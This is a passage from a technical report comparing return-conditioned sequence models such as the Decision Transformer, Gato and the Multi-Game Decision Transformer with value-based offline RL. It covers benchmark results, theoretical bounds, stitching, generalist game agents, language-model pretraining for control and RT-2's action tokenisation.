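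The Decision Transformer did much better with a long history in its input. When it saw only the current step, its Breakout score fell to 73.9 and its Pong score to 2.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the recordings mix many stages of DQN's training, and the recent moves help the network identify which kind of player it is predicting.

D4RL is a standard collection of recorded control data. Its running and hopping tasks come with three kinds of recordings. "Medium" comes from a half-trained RL agent that scores about a third as much as an expert, "medium-replay" contains everything recorded while such an agent was learning, and "medium-expert" is an even mix of recordings from half-trained and expert agents. Across three simulated bodies and these three kinds of recordings, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, compared with 63.9 for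 CQL and 46.4 for behaviour cloning.

The lead over CQL disappeared when CQL was rerun on corrected data. Chen and colleagues had copied CQL's scores from its original paper. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) left those scores out because they came from an older version of the recordings, and ran CQL again on the corrected version. CQL then averaged 80.6 over the same nine sets.

The Decision Transformer had a clearer advantage when rewards were delayed. When Chen and colleagues withheld all reward until the last step of an episode, CQL's score on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, fell from 111.0 to 9.0 with the medium-expert recordings. The Decision Transformer's score hardly changed, from 107.6 to 107.3. The model receives the episode's total reward as part of its input from the first step, so it does not have to work backwards from the end.

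### The dispute over random data

One supporter of the general argument called the Decision Transformer the supreme counterexample to the view that imitation can't surpass its demonstrators, claiming that it had matched the best offline RL methods after learning from random trajectories. *RvS*'s first author, Scott Emmons, replied that Chen and colleagues had used random data only in a toy example, and that the model scored 4% as much with random D4RL data as with expert data. The supporter accepted the correction.

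The published figures support Emmons's claim, with two small qualifications. Chen and colleagues had not tried the random recordings in D4RL, so Emmons and colleagues ran Chen's code on them with its default settings. The Decision Transformer averaged 3.9 on random recordings and 100.8 on medium-expert recordings, so its random score was 3.9% of its medium-expert score. However, only half of the medium-expert data comes from experts, and Key-to-Door is a second toy task with random data.

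CQL did best on the random recordings, with an average score of 10.1, while plain cloning scored 2.9. Value-based RL therefore got more out of this data, but it was still far below expert level. A simulated body that moves its joints at random falls over or flails, so its recordings contain almost nothing that resembles running, and no method of combining them is likely to produce a good runner. These scores refute the claim about state-of-the-art performance and show that return conditioning did worse than CQL with poor data, but most of the shortfall from 100 probably comes from the data.

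Random data can be enough when the label is a state to reach. Emmons and colleagues also trained networks on random episodes, using a state reached later in the episode as the label. If a robot arm happened to push a puck into a corner, the episode became an example of how to do that, so every episode could serve as a successful example. After this training, a simulated arm reached its assigned goal 95.8% of the time on a door task and 81.8% on a pushing task, but a claw that had to rotate a valve succeeded only 14.8% of the time. The average over five tasks was 62%, compared with 58% for an earlier supervised method that could collect new episodes as it learned.

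The same contrast appears in a medium-sized maze with a four-legged robot. On one set of recordings, the network with destination labels succeeded 67.3% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the same kind of network with return labels and 0.6% for the Decision Transformer. Destination labels are more useful for finding a route because they record where an episode went rather than how well it went. However, an engineer has to know what the reward is for in order to use them.

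Emmons and colleagues got these results from a plain network with two hidden layers that saw only the current state and the label. On the D4RL running tasks as a whole, including the random recordings, its average with return labels was 54.7, close to the Decision Transformer's 57.0. This counts against one version of the transfer argument. If a small network without a history does about as well, then neither the transformer nor the treatment of an episode as a long sequence explains much of the success on these tasks. (The Atari results, where the history made a large difference, are an exception.)

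They also tested how the simple network responded to different targets. On one set of walking data, a request for 100 produced a return of about 70, and a request for 110 produced 105. The recordings came from a mediocre walker and an expert, and the network could imitate either one but could not produce anything in between. Chen and colleagues had found a much closer match between requested and achieved returns on several tasks, including a walking task with more varied recordings. The request probably controls the behaviour more finely when the data contains more levels of skill.

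### When the high score was luck

Return conditioning treats every episode with a high return as an example of how to get a high return. This goes wrong when chance affects the result.

Take a single choice between a safe action that always pays 60 and a risky action that pays 100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise pays nothing. The risky action is worth 30 on average, so the safe one is better. Suppose the recordings contain both equally often, and someone asks the trained network for 100. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it takes the risk is

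$$P(\text{risky} \mid 100) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1$$

The network has learned the data perfectly, because everyone who earned 100 took the risk. But seven out of ten people who took the same risk earned nothing, and their episodes carry a different label. The network will always take the risk and average 30, and a larger network or more recordings would not change this.

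A request for 60 would select the safe action, so it may seem that one only has to choose the target well. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a small gambling game in which that doesn't help. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half of the time but loses 2.5 on average, and a third is also a gamble. If the recordings contain all three equally often, one third of the episodes that paid exactly 1 came from the losing gamble. A network that is asked for 1 therefore makes that gamble one third of the time, and its average return is

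$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 \approx -0.17$$

In their experiments, the Decision Transformer's best return with any target was −0.02. CQL learned to take the sure payment and got 1.0.

This problem was hard to see on the standard benchmarks because Atari games and simulated running are almost deterministic, so a sequence of actions that worked once will usually work again. Paster and colleagues point out that driving and conversation are less predictable, partly because the agent can't see everything that affects the outcome.

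Their remedy, ESPER, changes the label so that it no longer reflects luck. First, a network learns to sort the recorded episodes into groups that help to predict the agent's actions but not what the environment does next. The groups should then reflect what the agent did, not how lucky it was. A second network then learns the average return of each group. Finally, the policy learns to predict actions with that average as its label, in place of the episode's own return.

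In the choice between 60 and the gamble, ESPER would put the safe episodes in one group with a label of 60 and all the risky ones in another with a label of 30. A request for 60, now the highest label, selects the safe action. Paster and colleagues report that ESPER scored 1.0 in the gambling game. In Connect Four against an opponent whose play was partly random, it scored 0.99 out of a possible 1.0, compared with 0.80 for the Decision Transformer and 0.61 for CQL. In the number puzzle 2048, ESPER scored 0.81, the Decision Transformer 0.57 and CQL 0.70.

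The policy in ESPER still learns by supervised prediction. Its label, however, is now an estimated average return, which is the kind of quantity that value-based RL estimates. (Some later robot policies use an estimated advantage as the label, which brings the two approaches closer still.)

Moderate randomness doesn't always ruin the Decision Transformer's performance. Bhargava and colleagues added random noise to the actions of trained agents in the D4RL running tasks. With good training data and mild noise, the Decision Transformer lost about as much performance as CQL, but CQL lost less when the data was worse and the noise stronger. The researchers added noise only during testing, so the experiment doesn't cover the case in which the training recordings contain lucky successes.

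### What a requested return can guarantee

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out how far the achieved return can fall below the requested one. They assumed unlimited data and a network that fits it perfectly, so the result concerns the method itself and not errors in training. For an episode of $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step,

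$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f} + 2\right)H^2$$

The left-hand side is the shortfall. The function $f$ gives the target for each state, $f(s_1)$ is the return requested at the start, and $J(\pi_f)$ is the average return the resulting policy earns.

On the right-hand side, $\epsilon$ measures how random the environment is. In every state, each action must lead to its usual reward and next state with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The starting state may vary freely.

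The term $\alpha_f$ measures return coverage. From each starting state, at least a fraction $\alpha_f$ of the recorded episodes must have earned the requested return. It appears as $1/\alpha_f$ because rare returns are more likely to be flukes. If one episode in a hundred reached the target and chance affects one step in a thousand, lucky episodes can make up a substantial part of those the network imitates.

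The bound also requires the target to be consistent, meaning that it falls by exactly the reward received at each step. The Decision Transformer ensures this by subtracting each reward from the target.

These conditions are demanding. Suppose an episode has 10 steps and a highest possible return of 10, and $\epsilon$ is 0.001. If one recorded episode in ten reached the target, the shortfall is at most $0.001 \times 12 \times 100 = 1.2$. If only one in a hundred reached it, the limit is 10.2, which is uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 10. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that in some tasks the shortfall does reach this limit, up to a constant factor.

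With no randomness, $\epsilon$ and the shortfall are both zero, so the policy is guaranteed to achieve any return that the recordings cover. This explains the good results on nearly deterministic benchmarks. But getting the best possible return requires knowing what it is and having recorded episodes that already reached it from the same starting state.

That condition can require an enormous amount of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic task with four states and two actions per state, in which the network learns the right first move only from extremely rare episodes. It needs on the order of $10^{H/2}$ recorded episodes, where $H$ is the number of steps in each, or about ten billion for 20-step episodes. Value-based RL needs only to have seen each good step in some episode, because it can combine steps from different episodes.

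They found the same problem in a simple simulation of a point moving across a plane, with 100 random walks as the recordings. The goal region gave a reward of 1 per step, and a ring around it gave −1. Any walk that reached the goal was likely to spend longer in the ring than in the goal, so almost no recording had a positive return, and the return-conditioned networks never learned to get one. When the reward instead increased gradually as the point approached the goal, the networks did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning, a value-based method.

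Value-based methods have practical weaknesses that this analysis leaves out. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found them unstable when data was scarce. The Decision Transformer beat both value-based methods they tried on a task where a robot hand manipulates a pen, with only 25 human demonstrations. With 5,000 expert demonstrations, the value-based methods recovered. When Emmons and colleagues ran CQL on the medium-sized maze with the four-legged robot, it never succeeded, although its published success rates there were 54% and 61%.

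### Joining parts of different recordings

The guarantee covers returns already earned from the same starting point. Stitching is supposed to achieve higher returns than those. An example with four places shows why this is difficult for a network that is given only returns.

Suppose the recordings contain three kinds of episode. One goes from A to M and ends with a reward of 0. Another goes from A to N and ends with 5. The last starts at B, goes to M and ends with 10. Nothing is random, and the different rewards after M come from different moves made there. The best plan from A is therefore to go to M and make the move that earned 10.

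The best recorded return from A is 5. Asking for 5 gives the route through N, although a better route is possible. Asking for 10 may not help, because no episode from A has that label and the network's answer depends on how it generalises. The only recorded visit to M from A earned nothing, so M looks like a mistake.

Value-based RL works backward from the end. The best known move at M leads to 10, so M is worth 10. Moving from A to M therefore also leads to 10, while moving to N leads to 5. This works even though the two halves of the plan come from different episodes.

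A long history can make the problem worse for the Decision Transformer. Even if it reached M, its input would show that it had come from A, and every recorded episode that went from A to M ended badly. A network that takes only the current state as input has a better chance, because its output at M wouldn't depend on where the agent had come from.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this by putting a wall in the moving point's way. Some recordings went upwards from the start and passed near the beginning of other recordings that led to the goal. The simple network from *RvS* did almost as well as the value-based methods, but the Decision Transformer failed completely because it kept reproducing the upward path. When the researchers added many recordings that went from the start in the wrong direction, the simple network failed too. It had apparently been following the most common path rather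 than using the requested return to choose a route. One of the value-based methods also struggled on this harder version.

These results make it unlikely that ordinary return conditioning stitches reliably. They also suggest that the network's success on the graph puzzle depended on choosing a new target at each node, which let it abandon a mediocre plan when it reached a node from which the data contained a better one.

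*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar idea into a general method that doesn't require a consistent target. At every step, the target is the highest return that any recorded episode earned from the current state onwards. A second network learns to predict this return by supervised training. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is never worse than one with a consistent target, and in their experiments it did better than both the Decision Transformer and the simple network from *RvS*.

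In the four-place example, the method would succeed if the data contained no episode through N. The agent would go from A to M, because that is the only recorded route, and at M it would raise its target from 0 to 10. With the N episode in the data, the highest recorded return from A is still 5, so the agent goes to N and never reaches M. Liu and colleagues therefore also define a version that looks several steps ahead, and prove that with enough steps it finds the best policy the data support. Earlier proofs of this kind had relied on dynamic programming, the backward calculation that value-based RL uses.

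The result narrows the theoretical gap between prediction and RL. However, to prefer M at A, any method has to credit the first step of one episode with the reward from another, which is what value estimates are for. Other repairs use RL methods directly. Liu and colleagues describe one that first trains a value-based method, then uses its estimates to relabel the returns in the Decision Transformer's training data.

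### Compared with copying the best episodes

If return conditioning mostly reproduces good recorded episodes, it should do about as well as the simpler procedure of discarding the bad episodes and cloning the rest. Chen and colleagues compared the two. On the medium and medium-replay recordings, cloning the top 10% of the data scored 56.7 on average, and the Decision Transformer scored 56.1. They objected that finding the right percentage requires trying several in the environment. This is true, but choosing a target return has the same drawback, and Emmons and colleagues had to tune theirs for every task.

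Filtering did much worse on Atari, where the whole dataset was small. Cloning the top 10% scored 2.5 in Pong and 28.5 in Breakout, compared with 106.1 and 267.5 for the Decision Transformer. Poor episodes still show how a game works, such as how the ball bounces, and a network trained on all the episodes can use that information. This is consistent with the theory from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, whose guarantees for filtering and for return conditioning are nearly the same, except that filtering has less data to learn from.

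How good the Decision Transformer looks in later comparisons on control tasks depends on whether they include filtering. Bhargava and colleagues compared it with CQL and plain cloning. With ordinary rewards on D4RL, CQL scored 83.6 and the Decision Transformer 77.5. When the whole reward came at the end of the episode, the Decision Transformer scored 76.6, CQL 40.8 and cloning 38.7. The Decision Transformer also led on two robot-arm tasks with recordings from partly trained RL agents, where it succeeded 88% of the time with sparse rewards. Bhargava and colleagues concluded that it was the best choice when rewards are sparse or the data is poor.

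The methods ranked differently on human demonstrations. On three robot-arm tasks recorded by one skilled operator, plain cloning succeeded 91% of the time, the Decision Transformer 83% and CQL 46%. Cloning stayed ahead even with data from the least skilled demonstrators in the collection. All the demonstrators were trying to do the task, so there were fewer differences between attempts for a return label to capture.

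Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, repeated the sparse-reward experiments and added filtered cloning, keeping the best 10% of episodes for the running tasks and the successful ones for the robot arm.

| Sparse-reward tasks | Filtered cloning | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running tasks, average score | 78.2 | 75.4 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
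| Robot arm, lifting a cube | 94% | 92% | 60% | 46% |
| Robot arm, placing a can | 84% | 79% | 0% | 45% |

Filtered cloning scored higher than the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine D4RL datasets. The differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, so the two methods are probably about equally good on these tasks. But filtered cloning used a network half the size and trained in about a third of the time. Omori and colleagues explain the similar scores by noting that, when the only reward comes at the end of an episode, the return gives the network little information beyond which episodes were good.

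This suggests that the large gap between the Decision Transformer and plain cloning in the earlier comparison came mostly from choosing which episodes to imitate. Both methods still use reward to select from existing behaviour. In the D4RL recordings, an RL agent had produced that behaviour.

Omori and colleagues also trained a Decision Transformer on only the best episodes. Its D4RL average was 72.9, slightly lower than when it was trained on all the episodes, which hints that it can learn something from poor episodes here too. The evidence for this is stronger on Atari.

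These experiments provide little evidence about the effects of scale, because the networks had about a million parameters and each learned one task. When Bhargava and colleagues enlarged the Decision Transformer for Atari without adding data, its scores did not improve and may have fallen slightly. Adding data did help, and a network that learns many games at once, such as the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, trains on far more data.

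## One network for many games: the Multi-Game Decision Transformer and Gato

Training one large network on very varied text made language models general. In 2022, two groups tried the same approach for control. Google Research's Multi-Game Decision Transformer learned 41 Atari games with a single set of weights. DeepMind's Gato used one network to play Atari, control a robot arm and simulated bodies, caption images and hold conversations. Both learned by predicting recorded behaviour.

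### Forty-one Atari games

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) used data from DQN, the RL agent whose recordings the original Decision Transformer had used. The data covered two full training runs per game, from DQN's first attempts to its best play, and totaled 4.1 billion steps, or almost 160 billion tokens. The researchers kept all the bad episodes, but they included only games in which DQN had done much better than random play, so RL had already made progress on every game in the set.

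With the original Decision Transformer, someone has to choose a target return by hand, which is awkward for 41 games with different scoring. Lee and colleagues placed the return after the screen image in each step of the sequence, so the model learns to predict it. During play, a program shifts that prediction towards high returns before drawing one:

$$P(R \mid \text{expert}) \propto P_\theta(R \mid \text{history}) \times e^{\kappa R}$$

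Here $R$ is the return from this moment on, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the shift. Suppose the model gives a return of 20 a probability of 90% and a return of 30 a probability of 10%. With an illustrative value of $\kappa = 0.3$, the shift raises the probability of the higher return to 69%. A return with zero probability stays at zero. The model draws a return from the shifted distribution, picks an action to match it, and repeats the process at the next step. The small shortest-path experiment in the previous section used the same method.

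The largest Multi-Game Decision Transformer scored 126% on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. That figure is an average over the middle half of the games, which keeps a few very high scores from dominating, so it doesn't mean that the model beat people at every game. Compared with an online RL network trained on all 41 games together, the model scored far lower in Bank Heist (5 points to 1,070) and far higher in Breakout (291 to 33).

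The recordings averaged 101% on the same measure. Beating that average is a modest achievement, because the recordings include DQN's early play. Lee and colleagues therefore also compared the model's best three episodes out of 16 with the best recorded score for each game, and the model did significantly better in several games. This is some evidence that the method can exceed its best demonstrator, although choosing the best three episodes favours the model. They also tested without "sticky actions", which make the console sometimes repeat the previous button press, so the games were more predictable.

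RL networks trained on a single game each still scored higher than the Multi-Game Decision Transformer. Lee and colleagues wrote that they were "not striving for mastery or efficiency that game-specific agents can offer", and said the research was at an early stage. They claimed that their network came closer to the single-game networks than any other network that learned all the games together.

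"Multi-Game Decision Transformers" also tested whether performance would grow with model size, as it had for language models, by comparing versions with 10, 40 and 200 million parameters. Scores rose with each increase, roughly following a power law. Conservative Q-learning, the value-based method from the earlier comparisons, levelled off or improved much more slowly. The transformer's gains contrast with the single-game result in the previous section, where a larger Decision Transformer gained nothing without more data. Varied data may make the extra size useful. But three sizes spanning a factor of 20, with one training run each, are weak evidence for a scaling law. The scaling laws for language models cover sizes from a few million parameters to hundreds of billions.

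Poor episodes were also more useful here than in the simulated running tasks. The 40-million-parameter model did better when trained on all the recordings than on only the best 10%, and it also did better than a clone trained on that 10%. Return conditioning worked less well with a convolutional network, an older design for images, than with a transformer. On the running tasks, a small plain network had done about as well as the Decision Transformer.

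To test the model on new games, Lee and colleagues held back Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. They fine-tuned it on each one separately, using 500,000 recorded steps, 1% of the available data. It did better on all five than networks pretrained by other methods, and larger versions did better than smaller ones. But the baseline without pretraining was a conservative Q-learning network, not the same transformer with random weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much the transformer gained from the other 41 games. The original Decision Transformer had already learned to play Pong well without pretraining from the same amount of data.

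### Turning pictures and torques into tokens

Atari games share a screen format and a set of 18 joystick actions. Gato had to handle tasks with nothing like that in common, so Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, converted all of them into one kind of sequence:

- Text becomes pieces of words, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- An image becomes squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order, which a small network converts into the form the transformer uses.
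- Button presses become whole numbers below 1,024.
- Continuous values, such as joint angles and torques, go through a formula that squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1. That range has 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 32,000. A torque of zero falls in the middle and becomes a token near 32,512.

Gato represents an episode as a long sequence of observation and action tokens. To move a robot arm, it outputs one token for each part of the command, and a program converts them back into physical values.

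Gato's training loss is the usual log-loss, but it counts only text and actions, so Gato isn't directly trained to predict the next image or sensor reading. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer doesn't predict images either. This weakens one argument for sequence models from earlier in the report, that a network which predicts whole recordings also learns how the world responds to actions.

Gato's main training uses no return labels. Reed and colleagues instead kept only episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert's return, so the method is filtered behaviour cloning on a very large scale. They put part of a successful demonstration at the start of Gato's input to indicate which task it should do. The input holds only 1,024 tokens, so in games with images it covers a few moments of play.

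### Copying hundreds of RL agents

Reed and colleagues trained Gato on 604 tasks. Of these, 596 were control tasks, which made up 85% of the training mix. For the simulated tasks, they recorded the behaviour of specialist RL agents, at or near the state of the art, as those agents trained. Even the robot-arm recordings came from agents that had learned in simulation. Gato therefore learned to reproduce good behaviour that other agents had already learned through RL.

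The full Gato model has 1.18 billion parameters, a size Reed and colleagues chose so that the model could control a physical robot in real time. It earned more than half of the expert's score on over 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human in 23 of 51 Atari games, but the RL agents that produced its training data still played better.

A second network of the same size, trained only on Atari, beat the average human in 44 games, the same games in which the RL agents that generated its training data had done so. In the other seven, both the network and the agents scored below the human average. We would expect this pattern if the data-distribution objection is right. Fitting hundreds of policies into one network is a real engineering result, but it is little evidence of whether a network trained on prediction could have found those policies without RL.

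Larger versions of Gato also did better after the same amount of training data, with performance rising from 79 million to 364 million to 1.18 billion parameters. This comparison used the training tasks, so it shows how closely a larger network can approach the performance of the experts it learned from.

To test whether Gato could learn new tasks, Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from the training data and fine-tuned the 364-million-parameter version on a few demonstrations of each. They compared it with networks pretrained on narrower data and with one trained from random weights.

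| Held-out task | Most useful pretraining | Pretraining on text and images only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | All data, then similar tasks only | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | All data, by a small margin | Worse than no pretraining |
| Collecting apples in a 3D maze | Similar tasks were enough | Some benefit |
| Boxing on Atari | None: random weights did best | No benefit |

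Reed and colleagues suggest that Boxing looked too different from the other data for anything to carry over. The apple task has fairly natural-looking images, which may be why captions and photographs helped.

The best result on a new task came from the robot arm. Before fine-tuning, all of Gato's stacking data showed a red block going on a blue one. After fine-tuning on 500 human demonstrations of blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time, while a cloning network trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato's fine-tuning also included simulated demonstrations of the new task, which may explain part of the difference, but the size of the gap suggests that its earlier training on stacking helped considerably.

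### The argument over Gato

Gwern considered Gato strong evidence that one large network would eventually learn tasks of every kind. Earlier attempts to train one network on many tasks had often failed, but those problems had largely disappeared in Gato, which was about 150 times smaller than GPT-3. Gato performed worse than specialised systems, but this mattered little to Gwern because GPT-2 often had too. Gwern cared more about whether performance rose with scale and whether the remaining problems looked easy to fix.

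Gwern was answering a sceptic who thought the gains on held-out tasks looked small. The sceptic had argued that someone who has read a forklift's manual learns to drive it faster, but that Gato's training on text didn't seem to help it with physical tasks. The table mostly supports this, apart from the apple task. After Gwern's reply, the sceptic agreed that large pretrained models were the future because they need few examples, but still questioned how well they share knowledge between tasks. A workshop review, *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), likewise concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from learning its tasks together.

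Other sceptics objected that a network trained to imitate experts can't greatly outperform them, whatever its size. Gwern answered that an imitator can avoid its teachers' random mistakes and combine the strengths of different teachers. By Gwern's reading of the results, Gato had equalled or beaten the expert on about a third of its tasks. It is plausible that an imitator can avoid random mistakes, and after fine-tuning on 100 to 1,000 episodes, Gato stacked blocks better than the agent it had copied. There is less support for the claim about combining strengths, because Gato had no return label, and the Decision Transformer, which has one, was unreliable at joining recordings.

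Another criticism was that Gato can't practise inside a simulation of its own, as the RL agent Dreamer does. One supporter suggested that predicting one step after another would teach a network much the same thing. But Gato wasn't trained to predict the next observation, which weakens that reply.

Gwern's comparison with the early GPT models is fair with respect to scores. But the main scaling curve covers tasks for which expert data existed, and the dispute was about tasks without it. The evidence on that dispute was limited but favourable. Larger versions of Gato needed fewer episodes to learn to stack new shapes, and larger Multi-Game Decision Transformers did better on the five held-out games, though both still needed recordings of the new task.

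Training a much larger Gato would have been the obvious next experiment. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) describes the computation needed to train such policies from scratch as a bottleneck, and notes that researchers have turned to building on pretrained text and image models.

### New levels of familiar games

A new level of a familiar game should be easier to handle than a new game. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) tested offline methods on new levels in Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with levels generated by a program. Each game had 200 levels for training, 50 for choosing settings and 100 for the final test. Agents using PPO, a standard online RL algorithm, learned by playing the training levels and then supplied a million steps of expert play. Six offline methods learned from this data: plain behaviour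 cloning, cloning with a transformer, the Decision Transformer and three value-based methods.

All six methods scored below PPO on both the training levels and the new ones. Plain behavioral cloning scored highest of the six, even when half of the data was replaced with play from a less skilled agent. The Decision Transformer scored nearly as well as cloning on the training levels but much worse on new levels, where it did no better than the value-based methods. When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on a single level with expert data, most of the methods did about as well as PPO on most games, so the difficulty came from handling many levels.

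PPO had an advantage in the experiments on variety because each PPO agent played for 25 million steps, while the offline methods usually received one million. But giving the offline methods 10 million recorded steps from the same 200 levels raised their scores only slightly and left the gap between old and new levels about the same.

Varying the data helped much more. Mediratta and colleagues kept the dataset at one million steps but spread it over as many as 100,000 levels. Scores on new levels rose significantly, while scores on the training levels hardly changed. This matches the pattern Gwern had cited from online RL. Some of the gain may come from better demonstrators, because the team trained new PPO agents on each larger set of levels before recording their play.

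Mediratta and colleagues also used WebShop, a simulated online shop with over a million products, where an agent has to find and buy an item that fits a written description. They trained agents on 452 human demonstrations and tested them on 500 new instructions, where cloning got the best score and the highest success rate. Longer training improved results on the training instructions but eventually made them worse on the new ones. WebShop pages were too long for the Decision Transformer's input, so they compared only cloning and two value-based methods. The finding that sequence models generalise less well than online RL therefore comes from Procgen, where all the networks were small by the standards of language models and had no pretraining.

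### Generalist game agents in 2025 and 2026

Reed and colleagues had suggested that video sites might supply the control data that the web otherwise lacks, but gaming videos don't usually show which buttons the player presses. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected videos in which players display a picture of their controller that lights up when they press a button. A separate network identified the buttons from the picture with 96% accuracy. After removing stretches with little activity, they had 40,000 hours of people playing more than 1,000 games.

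NitroGen, a 500-million-parameter model trained entirely by behaviour cloning, tests supervised learning without RL-trained demonstrators. It takes one frame as input and produces the next 16 actions. Adding earlier frames did not help, whereas the original Decision Transformer depended heavily on its history in Atari. With no further training, NitroGen completed a fair share of 30 tasks in ten commercial games. It did about as well in games that generate a new world each time as in games with fixed layouts, which suggests it had learned more than particular routes.

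Magne and colleagues tested transfer to unseen games by leaving one game out of the pretraining data and then fine-tuning the network on it. They did this for two games and compared the results with the same network trained from scratch on the same data. Pretraining raised the task completion rate by an average of 10% in relative terms. With only 30 hours of play from the new game, the relative gain reached 52% on the type of task that benefited most, which would take a success rate of 25% to 38%. Knowledge from a thousand games carries over to another one, but the average benefit is small, and the network still needs demonstrations of the new game.

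In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) fine-tuned Gemini Flash-Lite, a pretrained model of text and images, to operate a keyboard and mouse, mostly using recordings of people playing 3D games. They then applied online RL on tasks whose success a program could check. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) gives a reason to go beyond supervised fine-tuning. In that project, supervised fine-tuning produced a capable agent, but the data lacked variety and the agent rarely coped with its own mistakes.

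SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, in the games it had trained on, and came close to human players. The Decoder reports that SIMA 2 also did significantly better than SIMA 1 on tasks in Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA, neither of which SIMA 2 had played during its RL training. The two agents have different base models as well as different training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much RL contributed.

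The SIMA Team also had SIMA 2 practise in new environments without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks, another scored the attempts, and SIMA 2 trained on its own experience. InfoQ (2025) reports that SIMA 2 improved this way on tasks it had previously failed. Reward thus replaced demonstrations in these environments, although the model that supplied the reward had itself learned from human data.

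Some of SIMA 2's abilities must come from Gemini's earlier training. The instructions in its game data were all in English, but it also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, and it chops down a tree when someone sends it emojis of an axe and a tree.

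## Carrying text pretraining into control, from simulated bodies to real robots

SIMA 2 got its French from Gemini's weights. Reusing weights like this is the most literal form of transfer from language models to control. An early test used simulated running, where the network's input contains no words. Later work used robots that follow written instructions, where knowledge from the web is more obviously useful.

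### Wikipedia and simulated running

The Decision Transformer normally starts from random weights. Reid and colleagues (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, instead started it from the weights of a language model, then trained it as usual on the D4RL recordings of running and hopping. The average score rose from 74.7 to 78.3 with a small model trained on Wikipedia and to 80.1 with GPT-2, and training was three to six times faster. Starting from a network trained to predict the pixels of images made the results worse, which suggested that language in particular was useful.

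It is hard to see why pretraining on Wikipedia would help with these tasks, since the network's input consists of joint angles, speeds, motor commands and returns, on which facts from Wikipedia have no obvious bearing. One conjecture was that text teaches a network to handle long sequences in which distant items depend on each other. The evidence for a benefit was also thin, because Reid and colleagues trained each version only three times and copied the Decision Transformer's scores from earlier papers.

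Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested the conjecture by pretraining on sequences that mean nothing. They invented 100 symbols and gave each symbol $i$ a random list of probabilities for the symbol $j$ that follows it:

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{u_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{u_{ik}}}$$

The numbers $u_{ij}$ are random and stay fixed. A program then used these probabilities to generate long, meaningless sequences called Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. The transformer learned to predict the next symbol in these sequences, then trained on D4RL recordings in the normal way. The table gives average scores over 12 datasets, including some from a four-legged body that the earlier experiments had left out.

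| Pretraining of the Decision Transformer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Markov chain, each symbol depends on the last one | 73.6 |
| Markov chain, each symbol depends on the last five | 71.8 |
| Symbols drawn independently at random | 71.3 |

Wang and colleagues trained each version 20 times on each dataset, so differences of two or three points in the average are unlikely to be noise. Longer dependencies between symbols did not help, which counts against the conjecture about distant items. Even symbols drawn independently, where there is nothing to learn except that all 100 are equally common, did at least as well as Wikipedia. The Markov-chain version also needed only 3% of the computation that Wikipedia pretraining took. (The comparison used the small Wikipedia model, so it leaves open whether GPT-2 would have kept a lead.)

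Pretraining on made-up data also helped CQL, the value-based method from the earlier comparisons, which uses a plain network that takes one state and one action at a time instead of a sequence. Wang and colleagues first trained the network to predict the next state in a made-up environment with random rules, which took about five minutes on one graphics processor. This raised CQL's average score from 78.0 to 84.9, or to 83.7 when the made-up states were independent of each other.

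Wang and colleagues doubt that the networks carried any useful features over from the random data. They suspect that pretraining leaves the weights in a state that makes later training run more smoothly. The exact cause is still unclear, but most or all of the benefit of Wikipedia on these tasks probably did not come from the content of the articles. Comparing a pretrained network with one that starts from random weights is therefore not enough to show that knowledge has transferred. The comparison must also include a third network pretrained on something meaningless, or else use a task that only the content of the pretraining data could help with.

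### Writing robot commands as tokens

Robots that follow instructions perform tasks of that kind. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Further training can turn it into a vision-language-action model (VLA), which produces robot commands. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, introduced the term and an early and influential VLA, also called RT-2.

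At each step, RT-2 controls a robot arm with eight values: one for whether to end the episode, three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one for how far the gripper opens. Every value except the stop signal falls into one of 256 equal bins. The model writes the stop signal and the bin numbers in that order, as in "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". If the range for sideways movement ran from 10 cm left to 10 cm right, each bin would cover about 0.8 mm, and 128 would mean almost no movement.

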